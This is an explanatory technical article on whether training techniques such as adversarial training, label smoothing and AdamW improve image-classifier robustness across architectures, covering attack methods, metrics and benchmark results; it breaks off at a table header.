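# Do adversarial training, label smoothing and optimiser choice improve robustness across architectures?

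## What would count as a general improvement in robustness?

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when something disturbs its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. A network may label three quarters of the test photographs correctly, then get nearly all of them wrong once an attacker has added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Fog also lowers its accuracy, and so does a change in the software that shrinks the photographs to the right size, though by much less.

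Researchers have proposed many changes to training to improve robustness. Adversarial training uses attacked images, and data augmentation uses randomly distorted ones. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other classes. Researchers can also change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark to compare such techniques and objected that earlier studies had tried them on few architectures and few kinds of disturbance. A gain found that way may vanish when the architecture or the disturbance changes.

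### Four kinds of disturbance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the model err. For example, an attacker could take a photograph of a dog that the network labels correctly and compute how to alter its pixels so that the label changes. A change usually counts as small if its size, measured in a chosen norm, is within a budget ε. The norm combines the changes to all the pixels into a single number.

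A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and 4/255 allows half that. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of pretrained image models, uses the budgets below. The last two columns show what each budget permits on a 224 × 224 photograph. Attacks compute with decimals, so they can change a number by a fraction of a level.

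| Norm | Budget ε | If spread evenly over the image | If concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 levels on every number | still at most 4 levels on any number |
| ℓ2 | 2 | about 1.3 levels on every number | 4 numbers pushed from 0 to 255 |
| ℓ1 | 75 | about 0.13 of a level on every number | 75 numbers pushed from 0 to 255 |

A perturbation budget can only be interpreted alongside its norm, and papers sometimes mismatch the two. Tang and colleagues give their ℓ1 budgets as 0.5, 2 and 8 in the main text, but their appendix lists those values as the ℓ2 budgets and gives the ℓ1 budgets as 100, 400 and 1,600. The main text probably reports the ℓ2 values by mistake.

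Common corruptions are image distortions that are not designed to fool a model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test set, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 of them, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. Corruption robustness is average performance over distortions chosen without reference to the model, whereas adversarial robustness is performance in the worst case within the attack budget, tailored to the model being tested. A model can therefore do well on average under corruption and still do very badly under attack.

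In a natural distribution shift, the test photographs are unaltered but differ in kind from those in training. ImageNet-A is the usual example. As *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes, its makers downloaded many images for ImageNet classes and discarded those that a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. That left 7,500 photographs, which, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), belong to 200 of the 1,000 classes. This filter makes the set especially hard for ResNet-50, and the ordinary ResNet-50 in Tang and colleagues' benchmark gets 2.1% of it right. Other architectures may do better on ImageNet-A partly because the images were not filtered against them.

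Corruptions and natural shifts are better treated separately, though many papers group them as "natural noise". *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier work that found only a weak correlation between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural shifts in models trained from scratch, although later work found a stronger link when the set of synthetic corruptions was broad.

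System noise comes from the software around the model. This software must decode and resize a JPEG file before a network can classify it, and different libraries do this slightly differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, ran the same trained ResNet-50 on the same photographs and got 78.0% accuracy with one resizing method from the OpenCV library and 76.7% with another. Switching between three common decoders changed accuracy by less than 0.03 points. *SysNoise* (2023) also includes differences in the model's own arithmetic, such as using 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and reports drops of up to 9.97% in classification.

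### Four kinds of network, and the recipe behind each

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, using the same weights at every position, so it can respond to an edge or texture anywhere in the image. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones on coarser and coarser grids, which lets them cover larger regions. The last layer turns the result into one score per class. ResNet, ResNeXt, WideResNet, DenseNet and RegNet are all convolutional networks.

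Lightweight mobile networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet are also convolutional, but they are designed to use less computation so that they can run on a phone. An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels and all the channels (the parallel maps that different filters produce) in one operation. MobileNet instead applies one small filter to each channel, then uses a 1 × 1 convolution to mix the channels at each position. With 3 × 3 filters and many channels, this takes roughly an eighth or a ninth of the multiplications. ShuffleNet reduces computation further by processing only some of the channels in each block and shuffling the channels between blocks. These networks have far fewer weights for learning anything, including robustness.

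A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 photograph gives 196 of them. The model turns each patch into a vector with a marker for its position. In every layer, self-attention then updates each patch with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights computed from the patches' contents. Opposite corners of the image can therefore exchange information in the first layer. DeiT is a close relative of ViT. Swin Transformer restricts attention to local windows and coarsens its grid in stages. Both features resemble convolution, and Tang and colleagues found that Swin's robustness was more like that of convolutional networks than ViT's.

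An MLP-Mixer starts from the same patches but has no attention. It alternates two small fully connected networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). One mixes information across patches, separately for each channel, and the other mixes the channels within each patch. The weights that combine patches are fixed after training, whereas a transformer computes them for each image.

The robustness of these designs can't be separated from their training recipe, which includes the data, the augmentation, the regularisation, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). Tang and colleagues, for example, train their baseline convolutional networks for 100 epochs in batches of 512 images, with random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and label smoothing of 0.1. They use SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0001, and lower the learning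 rate along a cosine curve. The "aligned settings" still differ between architectures, because training the transformers and Mixers with SGD fails. Those models share most of the recipe but use the AdamW optimiser, a weight decay of 0.05 and a much smaller learning rate.

### How attackers search, and how the search can fail

Measuring adversarial robustness requires attacking the model. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It uses a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets more wrong. The attacker knows the model's weights θ and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is how much the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly.

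1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any value has now left the budget, bring it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then check whether the label has changed.

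For an ℓ∞ budget, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where y is the correct label and Π the projection. Tang and colleagues use 20 rounds with a step of 3ε/40, so a pixel value can travel 1.5ε in total, enough to get from the original to the edge of the budget with something to spare. A single full-size step, without the repetition, is the older and weaker attack FGSM (fast gradient sign method). Adversarial training runs an attack like PGD inside the training loop, as the inner half of a min-max problem.

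Mądry and colleagues had reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. But PGD as people actually run it can fall well short of that. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures partly to the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and partly to the usual loss, cross-entropy. Write z for the model's raw class scores and p for the probabilities it computes from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

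$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model puts almost all its probability on the correct class, p_y is near 1 and every other p_i is near 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein tested a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Its gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the scores by a large constant, the same attack measured the model's robustness much more accurately.

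Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries to the model. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. PGD has kept its reputation despite these results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still calls it "the strongest white-box attack to date" (white-box means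 that the attacker knows the model completely), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats it as the standard benchmark attack.

This problem is called gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist, so the model looks more robust than it is. Masking has been common: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes one sign of masking, which is that black-box attacks, which have no access to the gradients, succeed where white-box attacks fail. An attacker with more information should do better, so the reverse result means that the gradients are misleading. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*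 (2022) that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, when some cases of masking do not show them.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and robust accuracy measured with it is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled attack sets that matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 held-out defences under ℓ∞ and, given enough queries, on all 13 under ℓ1. They scored AutoAttack and their own sets by closeness to the best result from their own pool of attacks, which may favour their sets somewhat.

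### The metrics

Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For N test images, with f(x) the model's label for x and a(x) the attacked version of x,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

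where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Tang and colleagues use a different quantity, which they call adversarial robustness (AR). It counts only the images that the model got right to begin with:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy times AR, so robust accuracy and AR can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A has 60% clean accuracy and an AR of 50%, and model B has 75% and 42%. Model A has the higher AR, but model B has the higher robust accuracy, at 31.5% compared with 30%. Both metrics are valid, but someone deploying the model will usually care more about robust accuracy. The choice of metric matters most for techniques that lower clean accuracy, since AR doesn't include that loss.

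Worst-case attack robustness (WCAR) extends AR to a set of attacks A. An image counts as a success only if the model withstands every attack in the set:

$$\mathrm{WCAR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\cdot\prod_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of the images, the model's accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 40% when both are tried on every image. Averaging the two results gives 70%, which hides the lower figure.

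For corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, so that hard corruptions do not swamp easy ones. With E for the error rate on corruption c at severity s,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this over the 15 corruptions, usually as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which looks like solid progress. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error first, to get a relative mCE, the improvement disappeared. The newer network was better on corrupted images because it was better on all images.

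Tang and colleagues report 1 − mCE, so higher is better. Their figures don't seem to match that formula. A standard ResNet-50 gets 41.4, whereas an mCE of 76.7 would give 23.3. The number looks more like plain average accuracy over the corrupted images. Comparisons within their benchmark should still be valid, but not comparisons with mCE values from elsewhere.

The remaining test sets have simpler scores. For ImageNet-A it is plain accuracy. ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and the score is how often the predicted label flips. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes and tests whether models assign them lower confidence, scored by the area under a precision-recall curve. For system noise, Tang and colleagues take the standard deviation of accuracy across decoders and resizing methods, with a minus sign so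 that higher is better. This score can improve even when accuracy falls. In Wang and colleagues' results, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 75.6% across resizing methods, a standard deviation of 2.3 points. After adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, a network's accuracy varied by only 0.4 points but was about 54% throughout.

### The test for "general"

A training technique is a general improvement in robustness if it helps across architectures and kinds of disturbance, the gain persists under strong evaluation, and any loss of clean accuracy is reported. Testing whether it helps across the board requires comparing, for each combination of architecture and disturbance, two models that differ only in whether their training included the technique. The technique must improve robustness in every combination, so one clear drop in robustness is enough to refute the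 claim.

Weaker claims can still be useful. A technique that makes vision transformers more robust to everything covers one row, which is all an engineer who deploys only transformers needs. A technique that raises adversarial robustness in every architecture covers one column. A result for a single network under a single attack fills only part of a cell, because adversarial results also depend on the attack, the norm and the perturbation size ε. In Tang and colleagues' results, ViT beat ResNet under AutoAttack but lost to it under FGSM. DeiT beat ResNeXt under PGD at ε = 0.5/255 but lost at 2/255. Larger EfficientNets, another convolutional family, were more robust than smaller ones to PGD in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms but less robust in ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues found the same instability among models built as defences. When they moved ε away from the customary value under ℓ∞, all ten of their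 ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the ranking. A claim about adversarial robustness in general therefore needs evidence from several norms and several values of ε.

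## What happened when eleven training techniques were switched on and off across architectures?

Tang and colleagues' benchmark, published in 2021 and revised in January 2022, is the broadest attempt to test ordinary training techniques in this way. They compared networks trained with and without each of eleven techniques and concluded that none is "once-for-all", meaning that none makes every architecture more robust to every kind of disturbance.

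Earlier benchmarks mostly compared defences against attacks. DEEPSEC, for example, covered 16 attacks and 13 defences, and many others used small images such as those in CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues argued that architecture and ordinary training choices should be examined as closely, because slight differences in them can affect robustness more than a defence does.

### The eleven techniques

| Category | Technique | What changes when it is on |
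|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Knowledge distillation | The network also learns to match the probabilities of an already trained "teacher" network |
| Supervision | Self-supervised training | The network first learns from images without labels |
| Weights | Weight averaging | The final weights are an average over several points in training |
| Weights | Re-parameterisation | Each layer has parallel branches during training and a single filter afterwards |
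| Regularisation | Label smoothing | The target for the correct class is slightly below 1 |
| Regularisation | Dropout | Random parts of the network are silent at each training step |
| Data | Mixup | Training images are blends of two photographs, with blended labels |
| Data | AugMix | Training images are blends of several distorted copies of one photograph |
| Data | ImageNet-21K pre-training | The network first trains on a much larger set of photographs |
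| Data | Adversarial training | Training images include freshly computed attacks |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW replaces SGD |

Only adversarial training has attacks as its direct target. Engineers mostly adopted the others to raise clean accuracy, although AugMix also aims at corruptions.

Dropout works on activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. At each training step it sets each activation h to zero with probability p and enlarges the survivors to compensate:

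$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,h_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average activation stays the same, but the network can't rely on any single activation. At test time, dropout is off and all activations are used.

Weight averaging leaves the training steps alone. In its simplest form, it saves the weights θ at K points late in training and uses their mean for the final model:

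$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

Knowledge distillation changes the targets. A common form of the loss combines the true label y with the teacher's probabilities p^T, where p^S are the probabilities of the network in training (the "student") and β sets the balance:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p^{S}) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(p^{T}, p^{S})$$

This softens the targets much as label smoothing does, except that the remaining probability goes mostly to the other classes that the teacher scores highly for that photograph. Defensive distillation, an older technique with a similar name, isn't one of the eleven. It changes the number that divides the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Tang and colleagues describe it as a defence that obscures the gradient, which makes it an example of gradient masking.

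Re-parameterisation comes from RepVGG, a convolutional network. During training, each of its layers adds together a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution and, where the sizes match, an unchanged copy of the input. All three operations are linear, so engineers can afterwards combine them into one 3 × 3 filter:

$$W = W_{3\times3} + \mathrm{pad}(W_{1\times1}) + I$$

Here "pad" surrounds the 1 × 1 filter with zeros, and I is the filter that copies its input. The combined network computes the same outputs as before, apart from rounding. Merging therefore can't make the network more robust, so any effect must come from how the branches trained.

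ImageNet-21K has roughly 14 million photographs, around eleven times as many as the standard training set, in about 21,000 classes. A network pre-trained on it then continues training on the usual 1,000 classes.

### One switch at a time

Tang and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs, switching one technique on or off at a time and keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. The benchmark then tests each network against all four kinds of disturbance. Of its nine adversarial attacks, four have ℓ∞ budgets (FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and MIM, a version of PGD with momentum), three have ℓ2 budgets (PGD, DDN and C&W), and one has an ℓ1 budget (PGD). The ninth is a transfer attack, which computes its perturbations on a different model. The benchmark runs each attack at three budgets, which gives 27 adversarial tests.

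There were far fewer networks than tests. Mixup, AugMix, weight averaging, label smoothing and adversarial training were each tried on six networks, AdamW on four convolutional networks, dropout on four networks and ImageNet-21K pre-training on two. That makes 40 pairings of a technique with a network, out of a possible 392 if all eight techniques were tried on the benchmark's 49 human-designed architectures (37 convolutional networks, ten transformers and two MLP-Mixers).

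Some of these switches change more than one thing, even when the rest of the recipe is fixed. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K adds both data and computation. AdamW needs a learning rate and weight decay suited to it, so copying the values used for SGD would not test it fairly. Label smoothing differs because the benchmark's standard recipe already includes it, so measuring its effect means removing it.

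Toggling one technique at a time also shows only what it adds to one particular recipe. Two techniques might overlap, so that either helps on its own but adding the second brings no further gain. Mixup and label smoothing might overlap in this way, since both soften the targets. A technique that helps a plain network may therefore do nothing for one whose recipe already contains five others. Testing every combination would be impractical, because eleven switches have 2,048 possible settings, and each would require training an ImageNet model on several architectures.

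### The results

*RobustART* presents the full results for each technique as charts. The table gives figures for the clearest contrasts. The PGD figures use the adversarial robustness metric AR, which counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Technique | Family | Network | Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Convolutional | ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | 76.3 | 57.8 | −18.5 |
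| Adversarial training | Transformer | ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | 66.6 | 60.1 | −6.5 |
| AugMix | Convolutional | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 41.4 | 44.3 | +2.9 |
| AugMix | MLP-Mixer | Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 26.6 | 40.3 | +13.7 |
| Label smoothing | MLP-Mixer | Mixer-B/16 | PGD, 2/255 | 0.2 | 8.3 | +8.1 |
| AdamW | Lightweight convolutional | MobileNetV3 | Clean accuracy | 69.2 | 73.6 | +4.4 |
| AdamW | Lightweight convolutional | MobileNetV3 | PGD | 11.4 | 21.6 | +10.2 |
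| Dropout | Transformer | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 29.9 | 40.5 | +10.6 |

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more unevenly across architectures than any other technique. Even with clean images mixed into the training, ResNet-50 lost almost three times as many points of clean accuracy as ViT-B/16. Because AR leaves out this loss, ResNet-50's AR must rise by about 32% of its old value before robust accuracy improves at all, compared with 11% for ViT-B/16. Under a strong attack, an ordinary network's AR is close to zero, so either model can easily achieve the required rise. The requirement matters more at very small attack budgets, where the ordinary network still gets many images right.

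The loss of clean accuracy also matters for corrupted images. If the ImageNet-C scores are average accuracies, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 54% of its clean accuracy when the images are corrupted (41.4 out of 76.3). After adversarial training, it would have to keep 72% to reach the same 41.4. Tang and colleagues report that adversarial training improved robustness to adversarial, natural and system noise in transformers and MLP-Mixers, but they don't extend that claim to convolutional networks.

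AugMix improved corruption robustness in both networks in the table, but it helped the Mixer far more. Without it, Mixer-B/16 was 14.8 points behind ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but adding it brought the Mixer within 1.1 points of a ResNet-50 trained without AugMix and within 4 points of one trained with it. Dropout had a similar effect on ViT-B/16, which scored 40.5 with it, close to the plain ResNet-50's 41.4. A single training choice can make almost as much difference as the choice of architecture.

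Both large gains came in networks that started from a low baseline. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, yet in the adversarial-training comparison, the version trained without adversarial examples was nearly ten points less accurate on clean images. A transformer of that size overfits easily when trained only on ImageNet. Dropout may have helped on corrupted images by making the network better at classifying images overall. That is still useful, but an engineer whose transformer already has a strong training recipe shouldn't expect another ten points.

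Switching from SGD to AdamW raised MobileNetV3's robust accuracy, calculated as clean accuracy multiplied by AR, from 7.9% to 15.9%. Most of this gain came from higher AR. If AR had stayed at 11.4%, the improvement in clean accuracy would have raised robust accuracy only to 8.4%. The same switch made ResNet less robust, which is the clearest reversal in the study because both models are convolutional networks.

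Label smoothing increased the share of correctly classified images that Mixer-B/16 still labelled correctly under PGD by a factor of about 40, but PGD still changed the label of more than 91% of them. A gain under PGD alone could also come from gradient masking, in which case even the remaining 8.3% would overestimate the model's robustness.

There is less evidence on extra data. Tang and colleagues write that adding data can't improve robustness for some lightweight architectures. ImageNet-21K pre-training is the only one of the eleven techniques that adds new photographs, and they tried it on two networks. Their claim about extra data therefore rests on two networks at most, which is enough to provide a counterexample but not to establish a rule about lightweight networks.

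### Which differences are too large to be accidents?

Training a network with the same recipe but a different random seed gives slightly different results, because the initial weights and the order of the images change. Tang and colleagues give one value for each combination, without a spread over repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much of a difference comes from the seed. Repeated runs usually differ by a few tenths of a percentage point in clean accuracy on ImageNet, and accuracy under attack may vary more.

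The finite number of test images adds a second source of chance, which is easier to calculate. For an accuracy p measured on N images, the 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The margin of sampling error is at most 0.44 points on the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, and about 0.7 points on ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs, at an accuracy of 10%. Every difference in the table is several times larger than these margins. An unlucky pair of random seeds is also very unlikely to explain AdamW's 10-point effect on MobileNetV3 or the 12-point difference between the drops that adversarial training caused in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

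Small reversals are much less reliable. A technique that raises ImageNet-A accuracy by half a point in one network and lowers it by half a point in another may have had no effect in either. Reversals at large attack budgets are also less reliable, because ordinary networks have almost no accuracy left to lose. Mixer-B/16 without label smoothing scored 0.2 at 2/255. A budget of 8/255 permits all the same perturbations and many more, so the true score at 8/255 can't be higher than 0.2, and a technique could hardly lower it.

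"Once-for-all" is a very strict standard. Suppose a technique helps six architectures against three kinds of disturbance, but each true gain is only as large as the typical random error in measuring it. Each of the 18 comparisons then has about an 84% chance of coming out positive. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 18 do is about 4%. A study that counted every negative result, however small, would almost certainly reject this technique, although it helps everywhere. The strength of Tang and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on how large the biggest reversals were.

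Tang and colleagues used one setting per technique, so repeating their runs would not show how much the results depend on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the strength of dropout or the size of the attacks in adversarial training. MobileNetV3 clearly did better with AdamW than with SGD as they ran it, though the 4.4-point rise in clean accuracy suggests that their SGD settings may have suited it badly. ResNet did worse with AdamW, which could be due to AdamW itself or to a learning rate or weight decay that was wrong for ResNet. The study shows that swapping in AdamW at one setting isn't a safe way to make a convolutional network more robust, but it leaves open whether a well-tuned AdamW would also harm ResNet.

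The contrast in adversarial training is harder to attribute to tuning. A smaller training budget would probably reduce ResNet-50's loss of 18.5 points, but it might reduce the transformer's loss too, so tuning would have to affect the two models very differently to remove the 12-point gap. It is unclear whether the gap holds for convolutional networks and transformers in general. The transformer figures in the table all come from ViT-B/16, one of ten transformers in the benchmark, and Swin's robustness was more like that of a convolutional network. Results for ViT-B/16 may therefore not apply to Swin, and the AdamW results showed that those for ResNet-50 may not apply to MobileNetV3.

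More runs of the same kind also couldn't show whether AdamW makes transformers and Mixers more robust than SGD does, because these models fail to train with SGD. Testing AdamW's effect on a transformer's robustness would require comparing it with another optimiser, such as Muon.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse why the techniques behave differently across architectures. If a technique clearly failed on one architecture, their results can rule out the claim that it works on all of them. But without an explanation for the differences, the results give little basis for predicting how a technique will affect a network outside the study.

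## Does adversarial training help every architecture?

In the comparisons below, adversarial training made every architecture much more robust to the kind of attack used in training. The evidence is more mixed on whether it also protects against attacks in other norms or helps on corrupted or unusual photographs. Those results vary with the architecture, the training recipe and the design of the network's first layer.

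### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that the budget allows. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, write the objective, which comes from Mądry and colleagues, as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\right)$$

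where δ_i is the perturbation added to image x_i and p is the norm. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. For each batch of images:

1. **Attack.** Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image in the batch.
2. **Loss.** Pass the attacked images through the network and compute the loss against the correct labels.
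3. **Update.** Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and let the optimiser change the weights.

The next time an image comes up, it gets a new perturbation, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer work.

Adversarial training takes much more compute than standard training. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs another of each, so K attack steps multiply the compute for an epoch by about K + 1. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also reports that the time per epoch grows linearly with the number of attack steps. Adversarial training on ImageNet therefore uses very few steps. Singh and colleagues mostly used two, with the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. Training one of their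 networks with three steps for 300 epochs, instead of two steps for 50, took eight times as much compute and raised its robust accuracy from 47.5% to 50.2%.

### A linear example

A simple classifier shows what this training changes. It multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. If the total, called the margin, is positive, it picks the correct class. Suppose there is one strong feature with value 1 and weight 1, and 100 weak features with value 0.1 and weight 0.05. The margin is

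$$1 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 1.5$$

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.2 can lower every feature by 0.2. The strong feature falls from 1 to 0.8 and still supports the correct class, but each weak feature falls from 0.1 to −0.1 and counts against it. The margin drops to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A classifier that ignored the weak features would start with a smaller margin of 1 but still have a margin of 0.8 after the attack.

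In general, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so many small weights can together produce a large drop. Here the drop is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

One step of adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on the weak features. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and a learning rate of 0.1, the strong weight rises from 1 to 1.034 and each weak weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.046. The margin under attack grows from 0.30 to 0.37, while the clean margin shrinks from 1.50 to 1.49. An ordinary training step from the same starting point would raise all 101 weights.

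The loss of clean accuracy comes from images in which the strong feature is misleading. If its value were −0.3, the weak features would still bring the total to 0.2, so the original classifier would be right, but a classifier without the weak features would be wrong. Deep networks learn their own features, so this example shows why there might be a loss, but not how large it will be for a given architecture.

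### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy adjustable. It splits the robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. Each part has its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left[ \mathrm{CE}\left(y_i, p(x_i)\right) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta_i)\right) \right]$$

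Here p(x) is the set of class probabilities the network gives for image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack, and β sets the weight of this second term.

Standard adversarial training computes its loss only on the attacked image, which is altered to make the network misclassify it. TRADES alters the image to make the network's prediction differ from its prediction on the clean image, without using the label. Its loss adds the clean-image loss to this disagreement, weighted by β. If there are two possible classes and the network gives the correct one 90% probability on the clean image and 60% under attack, the standard loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The TRADES loss is 0.11 for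 the clean image plus 0.23β for the disagreement. At β = 6, a common setting, the disagreement makes up over 90% of the total.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared TRADES with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using two convolutional networks. ResNet-18 had lower clean accuracy with TRADES (79.7% against 82.9%) and slightly higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (47.6% against 46.7%). WideResNet-28-10 showed the same pattern, with 85.4% against 87.5% on clean images and 51.9% against 51.0% under attack. The 0.9-point gain in robust accuracy on each network is about the sampling margin for 10,000 test images, but the losses of 3.2 and 2.1 points in clean accuracy are well outside it.

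### Gains against the trained attack

Singh and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of architectures on ImageNet, because they trained all their networks in nearly the same way. They compared ViT with ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet that borrows some ideas from Swin Transformer. They also tested an "isotropic" ConvNeXt, which has ViT's layout, with 16 × 16 patches and the same grid size in every layer, but uses convolutions instead of attention.

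They also varied the stem, the part of the network that first turns pixels into features. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, 16 × 16 pixels in ViT and 4 × 4 in ConvNeXt, and converts each square in one step. A convolutional stem produces the same grid gradually, using small, overlapping filters over four layers in ViT and two in ConvNeXt. The convolutional stem adds about 8% to the computation of the small ViT and 3% to that of the small ConvNeXt.

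All the networks in the table trained for 300 epochs against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The last three columns give robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1.

| Network | Stem | Clean | ℓ∞ (trained) | ℓ2 (not trained) | ℓ1 (not trained) |
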